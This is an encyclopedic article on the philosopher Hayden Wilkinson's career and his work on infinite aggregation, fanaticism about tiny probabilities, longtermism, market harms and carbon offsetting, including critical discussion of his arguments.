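# Hayden Wilkinson: his career and his work on infinite ethics, tiny probabilities and the value of the future

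## Training, posts and main publications, 2011 to 2026

Hayden Wilkinson is a philosopher who works on ethics and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. He lectures at the University of Western Australia and was previously a research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2025. Most of his papers bear on how to evaluate "opportunities to do an enormous amount of good with very low probability", as Wolfson College put it in its profile *Hayden Wilkinson*.

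Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save 100 lives. The second has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 150 million lives, and otherwise saves nobody. Decision theorists call each option a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities (some of Wilkinson's papers say "prospect"). A lottery's expected value is the sum of its outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If every life counts equally, the first project has an expected value of 100 lives and the second 150. Expected value theory ranks lotteries by expected value alone, so it ranks the second project higher, even though a donor who picks it will almost certainly save nobody. A donor who prefers the first project is risk averse, meaning that they rank a safer lottery above a riskier one of equal or somewhat greater expected value.

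The sum also depends on the assumption that the last of those 150 million lives adds as much value as the first. That assumption comes from totalism, the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total value, summed over all lives. If totalism is combined with expected value theory, no probability is too small to matter, because a large enough payoff will always make up for it. Philosophers call this claim fanaticism, and Wilkinson argued for it in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022).

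In practice, such lotteries are most likely to arise in decisions that affect the far future. The far future may hold vastly more lives than the present, so slightly improving the chance that it goes well can have very large expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) defines longtermism as the view that, in many important practical decisions, the best options are those that most improve the prospects of the far future. He notes that many longtermists reach this view by combining expected value theory with an impartial ethics that adds up value across lives.

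### Queensland, Canberra and Princeton

Wilkinson studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Queensland from 2011. According to his 2023 curriculum vitae, he completed a science degree with an extended major in mathematics in 2014 and a first-class honours degree in philosophy in 2015. His interest in infinity seems to go back that far, because Giving What We Can's short profile, *Hayden Wilkinson*, lists only his Queensland degrees but mentions research into what an infinite universe would mean for morality, along with some work on the metaphysics of causation. He volunteered as a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. He was also an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. He returned there as a research analyst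 from January to October 2016 and co-wrote a report on the link between health and education.

Wilkinson then did his doctorate at the Australian National University in Canberra, from 2017 to 2021. His supervisors were Alan Hájek (chair), Frank Jackson and Christian Tarsney. His thesis, *Infinite aggregation* (2021), defends moral theories that add up value across people against the charge that they give absurd verdicts in an infinite universe. In 2004, Hájek and Harris Nover had described the Pasadena game, a gamble whose probability-weighted payoffs add up to different totals depending on the order in which one adds them. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), Wilkinson argued that the future of the world may be a similar gamble.

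He spent much of those years away from Canberra. In 2018 he was head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute, which had just opened. He received a Fulbright scholarship the same year, then was a visiting student at Princeton from November 2018 to July 2019 and a visiting fellow back in Oxford from November 2019 to March 2020. In 2020 and 2021 he was deputy chief executive of the Commission for the Human Future, an Australian body concerned with catastrophic threats to humanity. Two submissions to Australian public bodies also date from this period, one on the governance of artificial intelligence (2019) and one on foreign aid (2020).

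Wilkinson became a postdoctoral research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute in 2021 and a junior research fellow at Wolfson College in 2022. His undated home page lists the lectureship in Western Australia as his current job and says he held the Oxford posts "until recently". *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, published in *Ergo* on 2 March 2026, gives an Oxford affiliation but a Western Australian contact for him, so he had moved by then, probably around the time the institute shut. He has also been an associate editor of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* since 2023.

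### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 to study what someone should work on or fund to do the most good, judged impartially. It brought together philosophers and economists, and later psychologists. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt described its work as academic research that helps decision-makers do good more effectively. She credited the founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, with building a community of academics around such research. *History of GPI* lists 20 academic workshops over seven years, two series of memorial lectures, a summer fellowship and a training programme for economists working towards doctorates. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, but its history gives no reason for the closure.

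The institute was an unusually good place for Wilkinson to debate fanaticism. One heading in its list of publications mentions the topic, and his colleagues there took different positions on it. Tarsney wrote "Against Anti-Fanaticism", while Jacob Barrett wrote "In Defence of Moderation".

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. In February 2023 it recommended £2,065,000 for the institute's running costs, and it later added two grants totalling £2,395,000. It counted all of this as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, which is a practical interest, but the research it funded was often not practical. Some of the research was even awkward for Open Philanthropy's cause, since Wilkinson, in his paper on the value of the future, finds a serious problem in a common argument for longtermism.

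### Publications and collaborators

Wilkinson's main papers fall into three groups, which overlap in time. The papers on infinite worlds grew out of his thesis and appeared between 2020 and 2024. Those on tiny probabilities and risk begin with "In Defense of Fanaticism" and include "Can Risk Aversion Survive the Long Run?" and "Egyptology and Fanaticism". The third group, on lotteries with no defined expected value, includes "Flummoxing Expectations" (2024) and the *Ergo* article, which had circulated as a working paper since September 2022.

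He wrote nearly all of these alone. The exception is "Longtermism in an Infinite World", a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which he wrote with Tarsney, a former supervisor who became a colleague at the institute. Wilkinson also wrote "A Critical Approach to Critiquing Economics" with the economist Geoffrey Brennan. According to PhilPeople's list of the department's publications at the University of Western Australia, that chapter is in a 2024 book on the ethics of consumption. He wrote a paper on carbon offsetting with the philosophers Tyler John and Amanda Askell. It is one of his two substantial pieces in applied ethics, both of which are about what a person owes to strangers whom an ordinary purchase may harm, usually with a very small probability.

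### Two papers in applied ethics

In *Market Harms and Market Benefits*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that the effects of a purchase on the prices other people face matter morally. John Stuart Mill, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Ronald Dworkin all thought people could ignore these effects. Extra demand raises the price of every unit sold, which transfers money from the other buyers to the sellers. If someone spends an amount S, the transfer is roughly S / (e_s + |e_d|), where the elasticities e_s and e_d measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. For quinoa, the supply figure is 0.43 and the demand figure is at most 0.29, so spending $10 transfers about $13.90 or more, mostly from richer consumers to poorer farmers. For wheat, the same spending transfers $5 to $67, and Wilkinson takes the money to flow from poor to rich.

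Wilkinson accepts that buying a single loaf usually doesn't change any price. But if sellers revise their prices once every thousand sales, and the buyer has no idea how close the next revision is, each purchase has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the rise that a thousand purchases would cause, so the expected transfer is the same. He concludes that a shopper who is nearly indifferent between wheat and quinoa is morally required to buy the quinoa. His weakest claim is about who is rich. He infers wealth mainly from nationality, and his list for wheat has China and India among the main producers and Italy among the main consumers. The case for quinoa is much firmer, because studies in Peru compared the incomes of farmers and consumers directly.

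The other paper, John, Askell and Wilkinson's *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (2024), is about people who fly and then pay for trees. They estimate that a return flight from London to Bangkok causes 0.0009 expected deaths this century, or the loss of about two weeks of someone's life. Defenders of offsetting say that removing the same quantity of carbon cancels the harm. John and colleagues reply that, because weather is chaotic, carbon released over the Atlantic in May and carbon captured in the Congo Basin in June each set off different storms and droughts. Flying and offsetting therefore still leaves some people worse off and others better off than if the traveller had done neither. On this view, offsetting is like an arsonist donating to fire safety, which helps people other than those the arsonist burned.

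The obvious reply is that nobody can foresee who will gain or lose, and that the offset returns everyone's risk to where it was. John and colleagues test this reply with a mercenary who fires into a crowd and then, before the bullets land, throws in a bulletproof vest that lowers each person's risk by as much as the shots raised it. The mercenary still acts wrongly, they argue. That seems right, but the mercenary was also trying to kill people, which air passengers are not, and this intention may explain much of why we judge the act wrong. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, also accepts that offsets probably shift climate harms, but defends them on the ground that shifting harms need not be unjust.

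Their more general argument doesn't depend on the mercenary. If helping strangers can make at least one wrong act permissible, we can imagine a series of acts that starts with that one and ends with murder, each only negligibly worse than the one before. It would be arbitrary to say that one act in the series can be offset but the next cannot, so murder could be offset too. John and colleagues think it best to conclude that no offset of this kind makes a wrong act permissible, though someone who has already flown may still have a duty to donate. The argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. Anyone who thinks "can be offset" is vague in the way "heap" is vague will doubt the small steps, and can still believe that some minor wrongs can be offset while murder cannot.

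## Comparing worlds that contain infinite value, 2017 to 2025

Totalism ranks one outcome above another only if the first contains more total value. Suppose someone can save either one stranger or five, and infinitely many other people will live good lives elsewhere whatever happens. If each life counts for 1, the total is infinite whoever survives. Neither outcome contains more value, so totalism gives no reason to save the five. The same is true of every act with finite effects, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it infinite. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) described this as a threat of paralysis, since theories that add up value seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does.

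Modern physics suggests that this problem is real. On the flat-lambda model, which cosmologists widely accept, the universe settles into a stable state and stays in it forever. On the theory of cosmic inflation, infinitely many other "bubble" universes lie beyond the part of space we can see. Either way, every physically possible small event probably happens infinitely often. These events include brains feeling pleasure and brains feeling pain, so the world's total value is an infinite positive sum plus an infinite negative one, which is undefined. This is a problem for utilitarians, and also for the many people who believe in rights and special duties but agree that, when nothing else is at stake, we should save the five because more good would result. In his thesis, *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson tried to show that they can still think so.

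### Matching people or matching places

Wilkinson starts by adding up the differences between two worlds instead of comparing their totals. Saving five people instead of one makes the five better off by 1 each and the one worse off by 1, and changes nothing for anyone else. The differences sum to 4, so saving the five is better. Almost every theory in the field gives the same result in this case.

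The theories disagree about what to match up across worlds when working out the differences. If we match people, a world gets better whenever some people's lives improve and nobody's gets worse. If we match places, meaning positions in space and time, a world gets better whenever some places gain value and none loses any. Philosophers call both of these Pareto principles. We can accept both in a finite world, but Wilkinson shows in *Infinite aggregation: expanded addition* (2021) that we can't in an infinite one.

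Two imaginary worlds, Sparse and Dense, contain the same people standing in an endless line. Infinitely many of them have lives worth 1, and infinitely many have lives worth 0. In Sparse, every block of ten places holds one life worth 1 followed by nine worth 0. In Dense, the people are reordered so that every block holds nine lives worth 1 followed by one worth 0. Both orders can include everyone because neither group ever runs out.

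| World | Place 1 | Places 2 to 9 | Place 10 | Total per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1 | 0 each | 0 | 1 |
| Dense | 1 | 1 each | 0 | 9 |

If we match people, nobody's life differs between the worlds, so the worlds are equally good. If we match places, eight places in each block have 1 more in Dense than in Sparse, and none has less. After n blocks, Dense has a total of 9n and Sparse has n, so Dense leads by 8n, and its lead grows with every block. A place-based rule therefore ranks Dense higher.

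Many readers will think we should compare the worlds by people rather than by places. Cain, who devised cases like this in 1995, thought them decisive against place-based rules. The objection gets stronger if everyone in Sparse gains 0.1. Each block in Sparse then totals 2, still far below 9, so summing by place still favours Dense, even though every person is worse off there. Wilkinson accepts that, on his view, it can be better not to improve people's lives. Amanda Askell, his co-author on carbon offsetting, objects that ethics is about people and is "not particularly concerned with the pattern of utility across spacetime".

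Wilkinson replies that matching people leaves far too many worlds incomparable. Suppose infinitely many people stand in a line, and we must let either every second person die (Half) or every fifth (Fifth). Half is surely worse. But suppose a defender of the person-based principle agrees that Fifth is at least as good as Half. We can describe two more worlds, Half* and Fifth*, with the same patterns of deaths but with the people in a different order. With the right order, some people are better off in Half* than in Fifth and nobody is worse off, so Half* is better than Fifth. Half is better than Fifth* for the same reason.

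If only the pattern matters, and not who is where, then Fifth* must also be at least as good as Half*. Fifth would then be at least as good as Half, which is better than Fifth*, which is at least as good as Half*, which is better than Fifth. This would make Fifth better than itself, so Fifth cannot be at least as good as Half. A similar construction rules out the reverse, so the two are incomparable. Wilkinson thinks we face a roughly similar case whenever our acts affect infinitely many future people.

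The argument shows that the person-based principle has a serious drawback, incomparability between worlds, but it does not show that location matters in itself. Askell, from whose work Wilkinson adapted the argument, accepts the incomparability rather than give up the principle. Wilkinson's own rule does agree with her principle when only finitely many people change places, so the implications of his rule that are hardest to accept arise only when infinitely many do.

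Critics also complain that counting by place isn't impartial. Wilkinson answers that his rule favours no person or region, because swapping the values of any finite number of places doesn't affect its rankings. Some infinite rearrangements do affect them, but that is true of any Pareto principle. For example, the patterns 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 0, each repeated forever, contain the same values in a different order. If the same people stand in the same places, the first pattern is better for some of them and worse for none. This reply seems right, and it works equally well for those who match people.

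### Summing over expanding regions

Most real choices improve some places and worsen others, so a Pareto principle alone won't settle them. Wilkinson's method, which he adapted from Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan, is called expansionism. Pick a starting point P in space and time, draw a sphere around it in four dimensions, and add up the differences in value inside. Then let the sphere grow. If one world eventually takes the lead and keeps it, wherever P is, that world is better. Formally, W₁ is better than W₂ if, for every P, there is some radius r₀ such that for all r > r₀:

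Σ_{x ∈ E(r,P)} [V₁(x) − V₂(x)] > 0

Here E(r,P) is the set of points within distance r of P, and V₁(x) is the value at point x in the first world. If the sum instead converges to 0 for every P, the worlds are equally good. A finite region of space and time can contain only a finite amount of value. We could expand over people's heights or names instead, but infinitely many people can share a name, so the first sum might be infinite.

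This rule, SE1, doesn't rank every pair of worlds. Economists have proved that nobody can explicitly construct a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies both Pareto and indifference to finite swaps. Wilkinson therefore asks only that a rule rank the options in choices that someone will actually face, and he finds three fairly ordinary cases in which SE1 doesn't. In one, a family that will celebrate Christmas forever moves house, even by a millimetre. From a starting point nearer the old house, the sphere reaches each Christmas there slightly before the matching one at the new house, so the sum flips between −1 and 0 forever. In another, a queen must choose between two dates for an eternal annual holiday. In the last, Rita can finish a paper that will save k lives or watch television, and either choice randomly changes who is born for the rest of time. The sum then behaves like a random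 walk, which returns to zero repeatedly however large k is.

His remedy, SE2, also counts how long each world leads and by how much. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the distances from P at which the worlds differ, W₁ is better when the following sum goes to plus infinity, and the worlds are equal when it stays within bounds:

Σ_i (r_{i+1} − r_i) Σ_{x ∈ E(r_i,P)} [V₁(x) − V₂(x)]

This is the area between the two running totals. By this measure, the earlier date is better in the holiday case, even if waiting half a year would make the first festival slightly better. Wilkinson defends this verdict by pointing out that a delay of a whole year would simply remove one holiday.

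He believes SE2 settles the other two cases as well, but the mathematics doesn't support this. In the Christmas case, he thinks the gaps between the two houses shrink fast enough for the area to stay finite. But the gap at the nth Christmas is roughly proportional to 1/n, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The area favours staying when measured from the old house but moving when measured from the new one, so SE2 doesn't rank the two options.

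SE2 almost certainly fails to rank the two outcomes in Rita's case. Wilkinson argues that the area must go to plus or minus infinity, because the chance of its staying within any fixed bounds shrinks to zero. This doesn't follow, because the area could instead keep swinging between ever larger positive and negative values. Reordering finitely many of the random effects changes the later area only by a constant, so by the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law the probability that the area goes to plus infinity is either 0 or 1. It can't be 1, because at any late stage the area has about a one-half chance of being negative. The same reasoning rules out minus infinity.

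This matters because real choices are like Rita's. For example, helping someone across a road delays traffic, which changes when children are conceived and therefore who exists. In an unpublished manuscript, *Chaos, add infinitum*, Wilkinson argues that neither Greaves's answer to unpredictable effects nor the expansionists' answer to infinite value works when the universe is both chaotic and infinite. He thinks we can still compare the outcomes if we accept "some peculiar implications about how aggregation works".

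### Relativity

A growing sphere in space and time requires a fixed way of measuring distance in both, and physics doesn't provide one. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2022), Wilkinson imagines a civilisation on the planet Erid that will last forever. A visiting spacecraft would set the planet drifting slightly but change nobody's life. Expansionism ranks the undisturbed world higher, because the sphere takes longer to reach lives on a drifting planet. But the drifting Eridians can equally regard themselves as at rest, and spheres drawn from their point of view give the opposite ranking. No experiment can show who is at rest. Special relativity adds to the problem, because observers moving at different speeds also disagree about durations, lengths and which events are simultaneous.

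We could let the ranking depend on the speed of whoever is judging, but then an agent could make an outcome better by accelerating. If we instead require observers at every speed to agree, we get no verdict about Erid at all. A more promising idea, which Frank Arntzenius discussed, is to use the spacetime interval, a measure on which all observers agree:

s² = Δx² + Δy² + Δz² − Δt²

The regions within a fixed spacetime interval of a point are the same for all observers, but they extend forever along the paths of light rays, so a single region can contain infinite value.

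Wilkinson's solution relies on the fact that nobody can affect anything outside their own future light cone, the set of points that a signal travelling no faster than light could reach. The available outcomes are identical everywhere else. If the starting point p lies in the agent's past, each region overlaps the agent's future light cone in only a finite volume, so the sum of differences is finite. On the resulting rule, W_a is better than W_b if some p and some r′ make the following sum finite and positive for all r > r′, and no p makes it finite and negative for all large r:

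Σ_{x : |s(x,p)²| ≤ r} [V_a(x) − V_b(x)]

The rule ranks the two Erid worlds as equal, as most people would expect. But because one favourable starting point is now enough, it can rank worlds in a circle. Wilkinson proposes to fix this with the area method from SE2, but he doesn't work out the details, and that method has the problems described above. The rule also has to handle spacetime curved by gravity, as general relativity allows. He shows how to adapt it to the space around a single massive body and conjectures that it works in most realistic universes.

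### Uncertainty about infinite worlds

Even with a perfect ranking of worlds, we wouldn't know how to choose between acts, because we never know exactly which world an act will produce. Expected value theory requires a number for each outcome, and these rankings don't provide one. Bostrom, Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham had proposed calculating the expected value at each location (a person or a place) and then comparing the results as if they were worlds. *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020, published in 2023) gives a counterexample to this method.

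In one example, a new energy source would benefit some people for a while and then pollute the world forever. The future consists of blocks containing 1 location, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. The benefit goes to block 1 with probability 1/2, block 2 with probability 1/4, block 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each location in that block gains 2, earlier blocks gain nothing, and every later block loses 1 in total. The losses never stop, so every possible outcome is infinitely worse than doing without the energy. Yet the expected gain is positive at every location: 1 in the first block, 1/4 at each location in the second, 1/16 at each in the third, and so on. Under the rival method, one should therefore take the gamble, even though it is certain to make the world worse.

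Wilkinson's alternative is to take expectations of differences. Choose one possible world W* as a baseline, measure every other world by its total difference from that baseline, and prefer the lottery L for which this sum is larger:

Σ_i L(W_i) Σ_l [V_i(l) − V*(l)]

Suppose a sure outcome is 2 units better than the baseline, while a gamble gives equal chances of the baseline and a world 5 units better. The gamble scores 2½ and the sure outcome scores 2, so the gamble is better. In the energy case, if the baseline is the world as it stands, the gamble scores minus infinity and doing without scores 0.

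When the differences themselves are infinite, a stronger version compares them with one another. Take a sure world with the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 and a gamble with even odds of 3 everywhere or 0 everywhere. Moving from the sure world to the best one adds 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on, which is more than twice what moving from the worst world to the sure one adds (1, 0, 1, 0). The gamble gives up half a chance of the smaller step for half a chance of one more than twice as large, so it is better. In general, lottery L_a is at least as good as L_b if:

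Σ_i [L_a(≽W_i) − L_b(≽W_i)] k_i ≥ 0

L_a(≽W_i) is the probability that L_a turns out at least as good as W_i. Each k_i is a cautious estimate of the step up to W_i from the world ranked just below it, in multiples of one chosen step. It must be a lower bound where L_a is more likely than L_b to turn out at least as good as W_i, and an upper bound where L_b is more likely to. The method does not rank L_a and L_b when even these steps are incomparable.

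Wilkinson derives it from stochastic dominance (a lottery is better if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach some level) together with other standard principles. His main argument is that a decision theory should help us get what we ultimately care about, which for totalists is a better world. He must therefore sometimes reject an option that improves the prospects at every location. In *Paradoxes of infinite aggregation* (2024), Hong and Russell explore and generalise this conflict between what is better for everyone and what is sure to turn out better. The two principles are incompatible, and Wilkinson gives up the one about individuals, as he did when he matched places instead of people.

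### What is left of longtermism

The case for longtermism rests on the size of the future, so it would be awkward if an infinite future undermined it. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, which became a book chapter in 2025, avoid choosing between the theories above. They use a principle that follows from nearly all of them. For each location l and each level of value v, take the difference in the probability that l ends up with v under the two lotteries, multiply it by v, and add everything up. Lottery P_i is better than P_j if:

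Σ_{(v,l)} v × [P_i(V(l) = v) − P_j(V(l) = v)] > 0

The sum must be the same whatever order we add the terms in. If two acts give a location the same probabilities, that location adds nothing to the sum. Rita's choice changes who exists in the distant future, but for all she knows, the changes are as likely to be good as bad at every location, so she can ignore them and save the k lives, even if the actual outcomes are incomparable.

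The same reasoning applies to much of what physics suggests about the far future. On some versions of the flat-lambda model, random fluctuations will keep producing conscious brains long after the stars have died. Our acts may affect which brains appear, but not in ways we can foresee. If we can predictably affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as though nothing else existed, and the totalist case for longtermism still holds.

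Some speculative possibilities don't fit this picture. Our descendants might create new universes, or build computers that run infinitely many minds. If so, making human survival more likely would also make it more likely that infinitely many people exist. If all those lives would be good, raising the probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is better than any finite benefit, which strengthens the case for longtermism. But if the new population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, the principle doesn't rank the options. It also doesn't rank them when we can make an infinite society more equal, with lives worth 3 and 4 alternating instead of 2 and 6. These choices affect survival and lasting institutions, which longtermists care about. A stronger, place-based rule could rank the options in some of these cases, but it faces the objections already described.

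Tarsney and Wilkinson think widespread incomparability would be a good reason to abandon totalism combined with expected value theory. They consider four ways of escaping the difficulty altogether, all of which weaken the case for longtermism:

- Discounting value simply because it lies in the future can make the sum finite, but it treats later people as less important. An infinitely large universe would call for discounting by distance as well.
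- Giving little or no weight to the impartial value of outcomes removes the problem, along with most of the reason to help distant strangers.
- Counting only those who will exist whatever we do leaves out nearly everyone in the far future.
- Ignoring very small probabilities would remove the new universes and infinite computers, but longtermists often rely on small changes in the probability that the future goes well.

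Both authors find these alternatives less plausible than totalism. They hope that the correct theory of infinite value will leave few real choices incomparable, but they admit that nobody has yet identified that theory.

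## The defence of fanaticism and the replies to it, 2020 to 2025

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor who can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The second studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could simulate blissful human lives forever, and there is a tiny chance that the donation would bring infinitely many of those lives into existence. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first proposed computing with positronium.

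Expected value theory favours the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100 and the bednets would save a billion people. Wilkinson admits that this conflicts with his own intuition, but argues that we should accept it because every way of avoiding it leads to something worse. He means his arguments to persuade people who reject expected value theory as well as those who hold it.

The infinite payoff isn't essential. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε > 0 and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that L_risky is better than L_safe:

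- L_risky: value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise
- L_safe: value v for certain

Only differences in value matter here, so the outcome labelled 0 may contain billions of happy lives. If fanaticism is true, the verdict in Dyson's Wager follows by stochastic dominance, because infinitely many blissful lives are better than any finite V. This step does not rely on any of the contested rules for ranking infinite worlds against each other.

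The definition covers which lottery is better, but not whether anyone is obliged to choose it, and it doesn't specify V's size. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Harris reads the arguments as supporting gambles such as lobbying for nuclear disarmament, but only if the potential impact is large enough.

Fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value theory. Expected utility theory converts the value of each outcome into a number called its utility, then ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted utility. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the theory is strongly risk averse, but it still ranks a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a trillion people above saving one person for certain. Under expected value theory, the chance would only need to be of saving more than a million. To avoid fanaticism, expected utility theory needs a bounded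 utility function, which never rises above some ceiling.

### Intuition, tolerance and mortality

Most people who reject fanaticism do so because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false positive as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results show people wrongly treating 1% as zero, but they are much weaker evidence that treating 1 in 10^100 as zero is wrong. Wilkinson's own arguments also rely on intuitions about tiny probabilities. In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) challenges the intuitions more directly, arguing that nobody can satisfy them in full generality without giving up one of three very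 plausible principles. One of these is acyclicity, which forbids ranking lotteries in a circle.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers an argument from tolerance. Nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any decision rule must allow a small margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore those with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson answers that this rule needs a margin of error too, which would let us ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a version in which the threshold varies from case to case, which is compatible with fanaticism.

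Bradley Monton objects that we only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-billion gamble to succeed. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when only the chooser's own life is at stake. The value of the whole world, however, depends on countless people's choices, and if they all maximise expected value, some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. But gambles average out only if they succeed or fail independently. In Dyson's Wager they largely don't, because if the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computers, everyone who bet on them loses.

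### Small steps and scaled-up stakes

Wilkinson's first argument for fanaticism comes from Nick Beckstead. It starts with the option of saving one life for certain. It seems an excellent trade to give this up for a lottery that saves ten billion people, with a one-in-a-million chance of saving no one. Each later trade multiplies the probability of success by 0.999999 again, in exchange for saving vastly more lives if the lottery succeeds. After about 13.8 million trades, the probability of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last lottery is better than saving one life for certain. Further trades can bring the probability as close to zero as we like.

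To resist this argument, we have to say that at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a slight drop in probability. A bounded utility function has this effect. One example is u(v) = v / (v + 1000), where v is the number of good lives. Utility rises with every life but never reaches 1. One life for certain has a utility of 1/1001, so a lottery with a smaller chance of success than that can't match it, whatever the prize. Wilkinson accepts that some people will think this a minor drawback worth accepting.

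His second argument against rejecting fanaticism appeals to Scale Independence, the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when we multiply every value in both by the same positive number. The bounded function above violates this principle. One life for certain has a utility of about 0.001, while a 1% chance of 10,000 lives has an expected utility of about 0.009, so the gamble is better. If we multiply the numbers of lives by 1,000, the safe option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble only about 0.01, so the safe option is better.

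A non-fanatic who keeps Scale Independence must instead accept that, at some probability ε, no prize is better than even the most trivial certain benefit. The non-fanatic holds that no payoff at ε is better than some benefit v for certain. If a payoff at ε were better than a smaller certain benefit, we could scale up both lotteries until the certain benefit was worth v, and the scaled-up payoff at ε would then be better than v for certain, which contradicts the non-fanatic's view.

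If the range from ε to 1 is divided into very small steps, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than any positive payoff at the higher one. Otherwise a chain of trades would lead from certainty down to ε. If the two probabilities are 0.4999999 and 0.5, for example, a 0.4999999 chance of 10^(10^10) good lives is no better than a 0.5 chance of relieving someone's itch. Choosing well would then require impossibly precise probabilities.

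People who favour bounded utility will give up Scale Independence. Wilkinson objects that, for a totalist, another life always adds the same value, and that totalism has no natural unit or zero point, so outcomes worth 1 and 2 could equally be labelled 1,000 and 2,000. But relabelling an outcome leaves the same people alive, while multiplying the stakes by 1,000 changes how many people live, so a theory can treat the two cases differently without being inconsistent. Wilkinson answers that such a theory must use facts about absolute amounts of value that totalism doesn't include. A totalist could add them by counting lives from zero. This would make the theory less simple, but that seems less bad than the absurdity he sees here.

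### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a version of an old objection to averageism, the view that an outcome is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. The objection is that, if averageism is true, whether it would be good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

The problem is most serious for those who reject Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed outcome to two lotteries never changes how they rank. The bounded function violates this principle too. It ranked 1,000 lives for certain above a 1% chance of 10 million. If we also count a million good lives lived in ancient Egypt, the ranking reverses, because the gamble then adds about nine times as much expected utility as the safe option. A donor using this function would therefore need to study Egyptian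 history before deciding where to give.

Those who accept Background Independence can still run into trouble through background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the value of events that the choice doesn't affect. Suppose the safe option adds a value of 1 for certain, and the risky option has a 0.01 chance of adding 1,000,000. The value of everything else in the world, B, follows a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 100. This is a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the normal distribution, and half of its probability lies within 100 of the centre. The chances that the world's total value reaches various levels are then:

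| Total value of at least | Risky option | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 96.86% | 96.83% |
| 0 | 50.50% | 50.32% |
| 1,000 | 4.14% | 3.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50% | 0.003% |

Stochastic dominance requires the risky option to give the total at least as high a chance of reaching every level as the safe option does. The safe option helps the total reach a given level only if the background would have fallen short by 1 or less. The risky option has a 1% chance of helping whenever the background would have fallen short by up to a million. It therefore does better wherever the chance of falling short by 1 or less is below 1% of the chance of falling short by up to a million. With this background, that is true at every level. With a normal distribution, it would be false at levels far below the average, because the tail thins out so quickly that nearly all shortfalls there are small.

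The same construction works for any ε and v, provided V is large enough and the scale is at least v/ε. The derivation shows that the risky lottery dominates, although one sentence in the published paper names the safe lottery instead. So a non-fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance must sometimes rank the gamble higher purely because of uncertainty about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson thinks this is less serious than having the ranking depend on what actually happened there, but still absurd.

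In the Indology objection, B is the value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know less than we do about ancient Egypt. Suppose years of research would reveal this value exactly. By Background Independence, a non-fanatic knows that, whatever the answer, they will judge the gamble no better than the safe option. But until they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to rank the gamble higher. Wilkinson calls this "deeply irrational" and considers it his strongest objection.

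Nobody's uncertainty about Egypt or the Indus Valley is this wide, since a limited number of people lived there. Wilkinson allows that we may know enough about Egypt to rule out such a distribution. It better fits our uncertainty about the rest of the universe, and he cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly this shape.

### Distant galaxies and the St Petersburg game

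Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), examine the costs on both sides. They call views that accept fanaticism "reckless" and those that refuse the trades in the continuum argument "timid", and find serious problems with each. One of their arguments against timidity involves people in a distant galaxy whom we can't affect. In this example, X and Y are two things we could do, and the numbers are happy lives:

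| | 98% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 100 | 0 | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y. But once we include the galaxy, we are comparing a 98% chance of just over a trillion lives with a 99% chance of 100 lives. On a timid view, at least one trade of this kind is not an improvement. In that case, Y ranks at least as high as X because of a galaxy that neither option affects.

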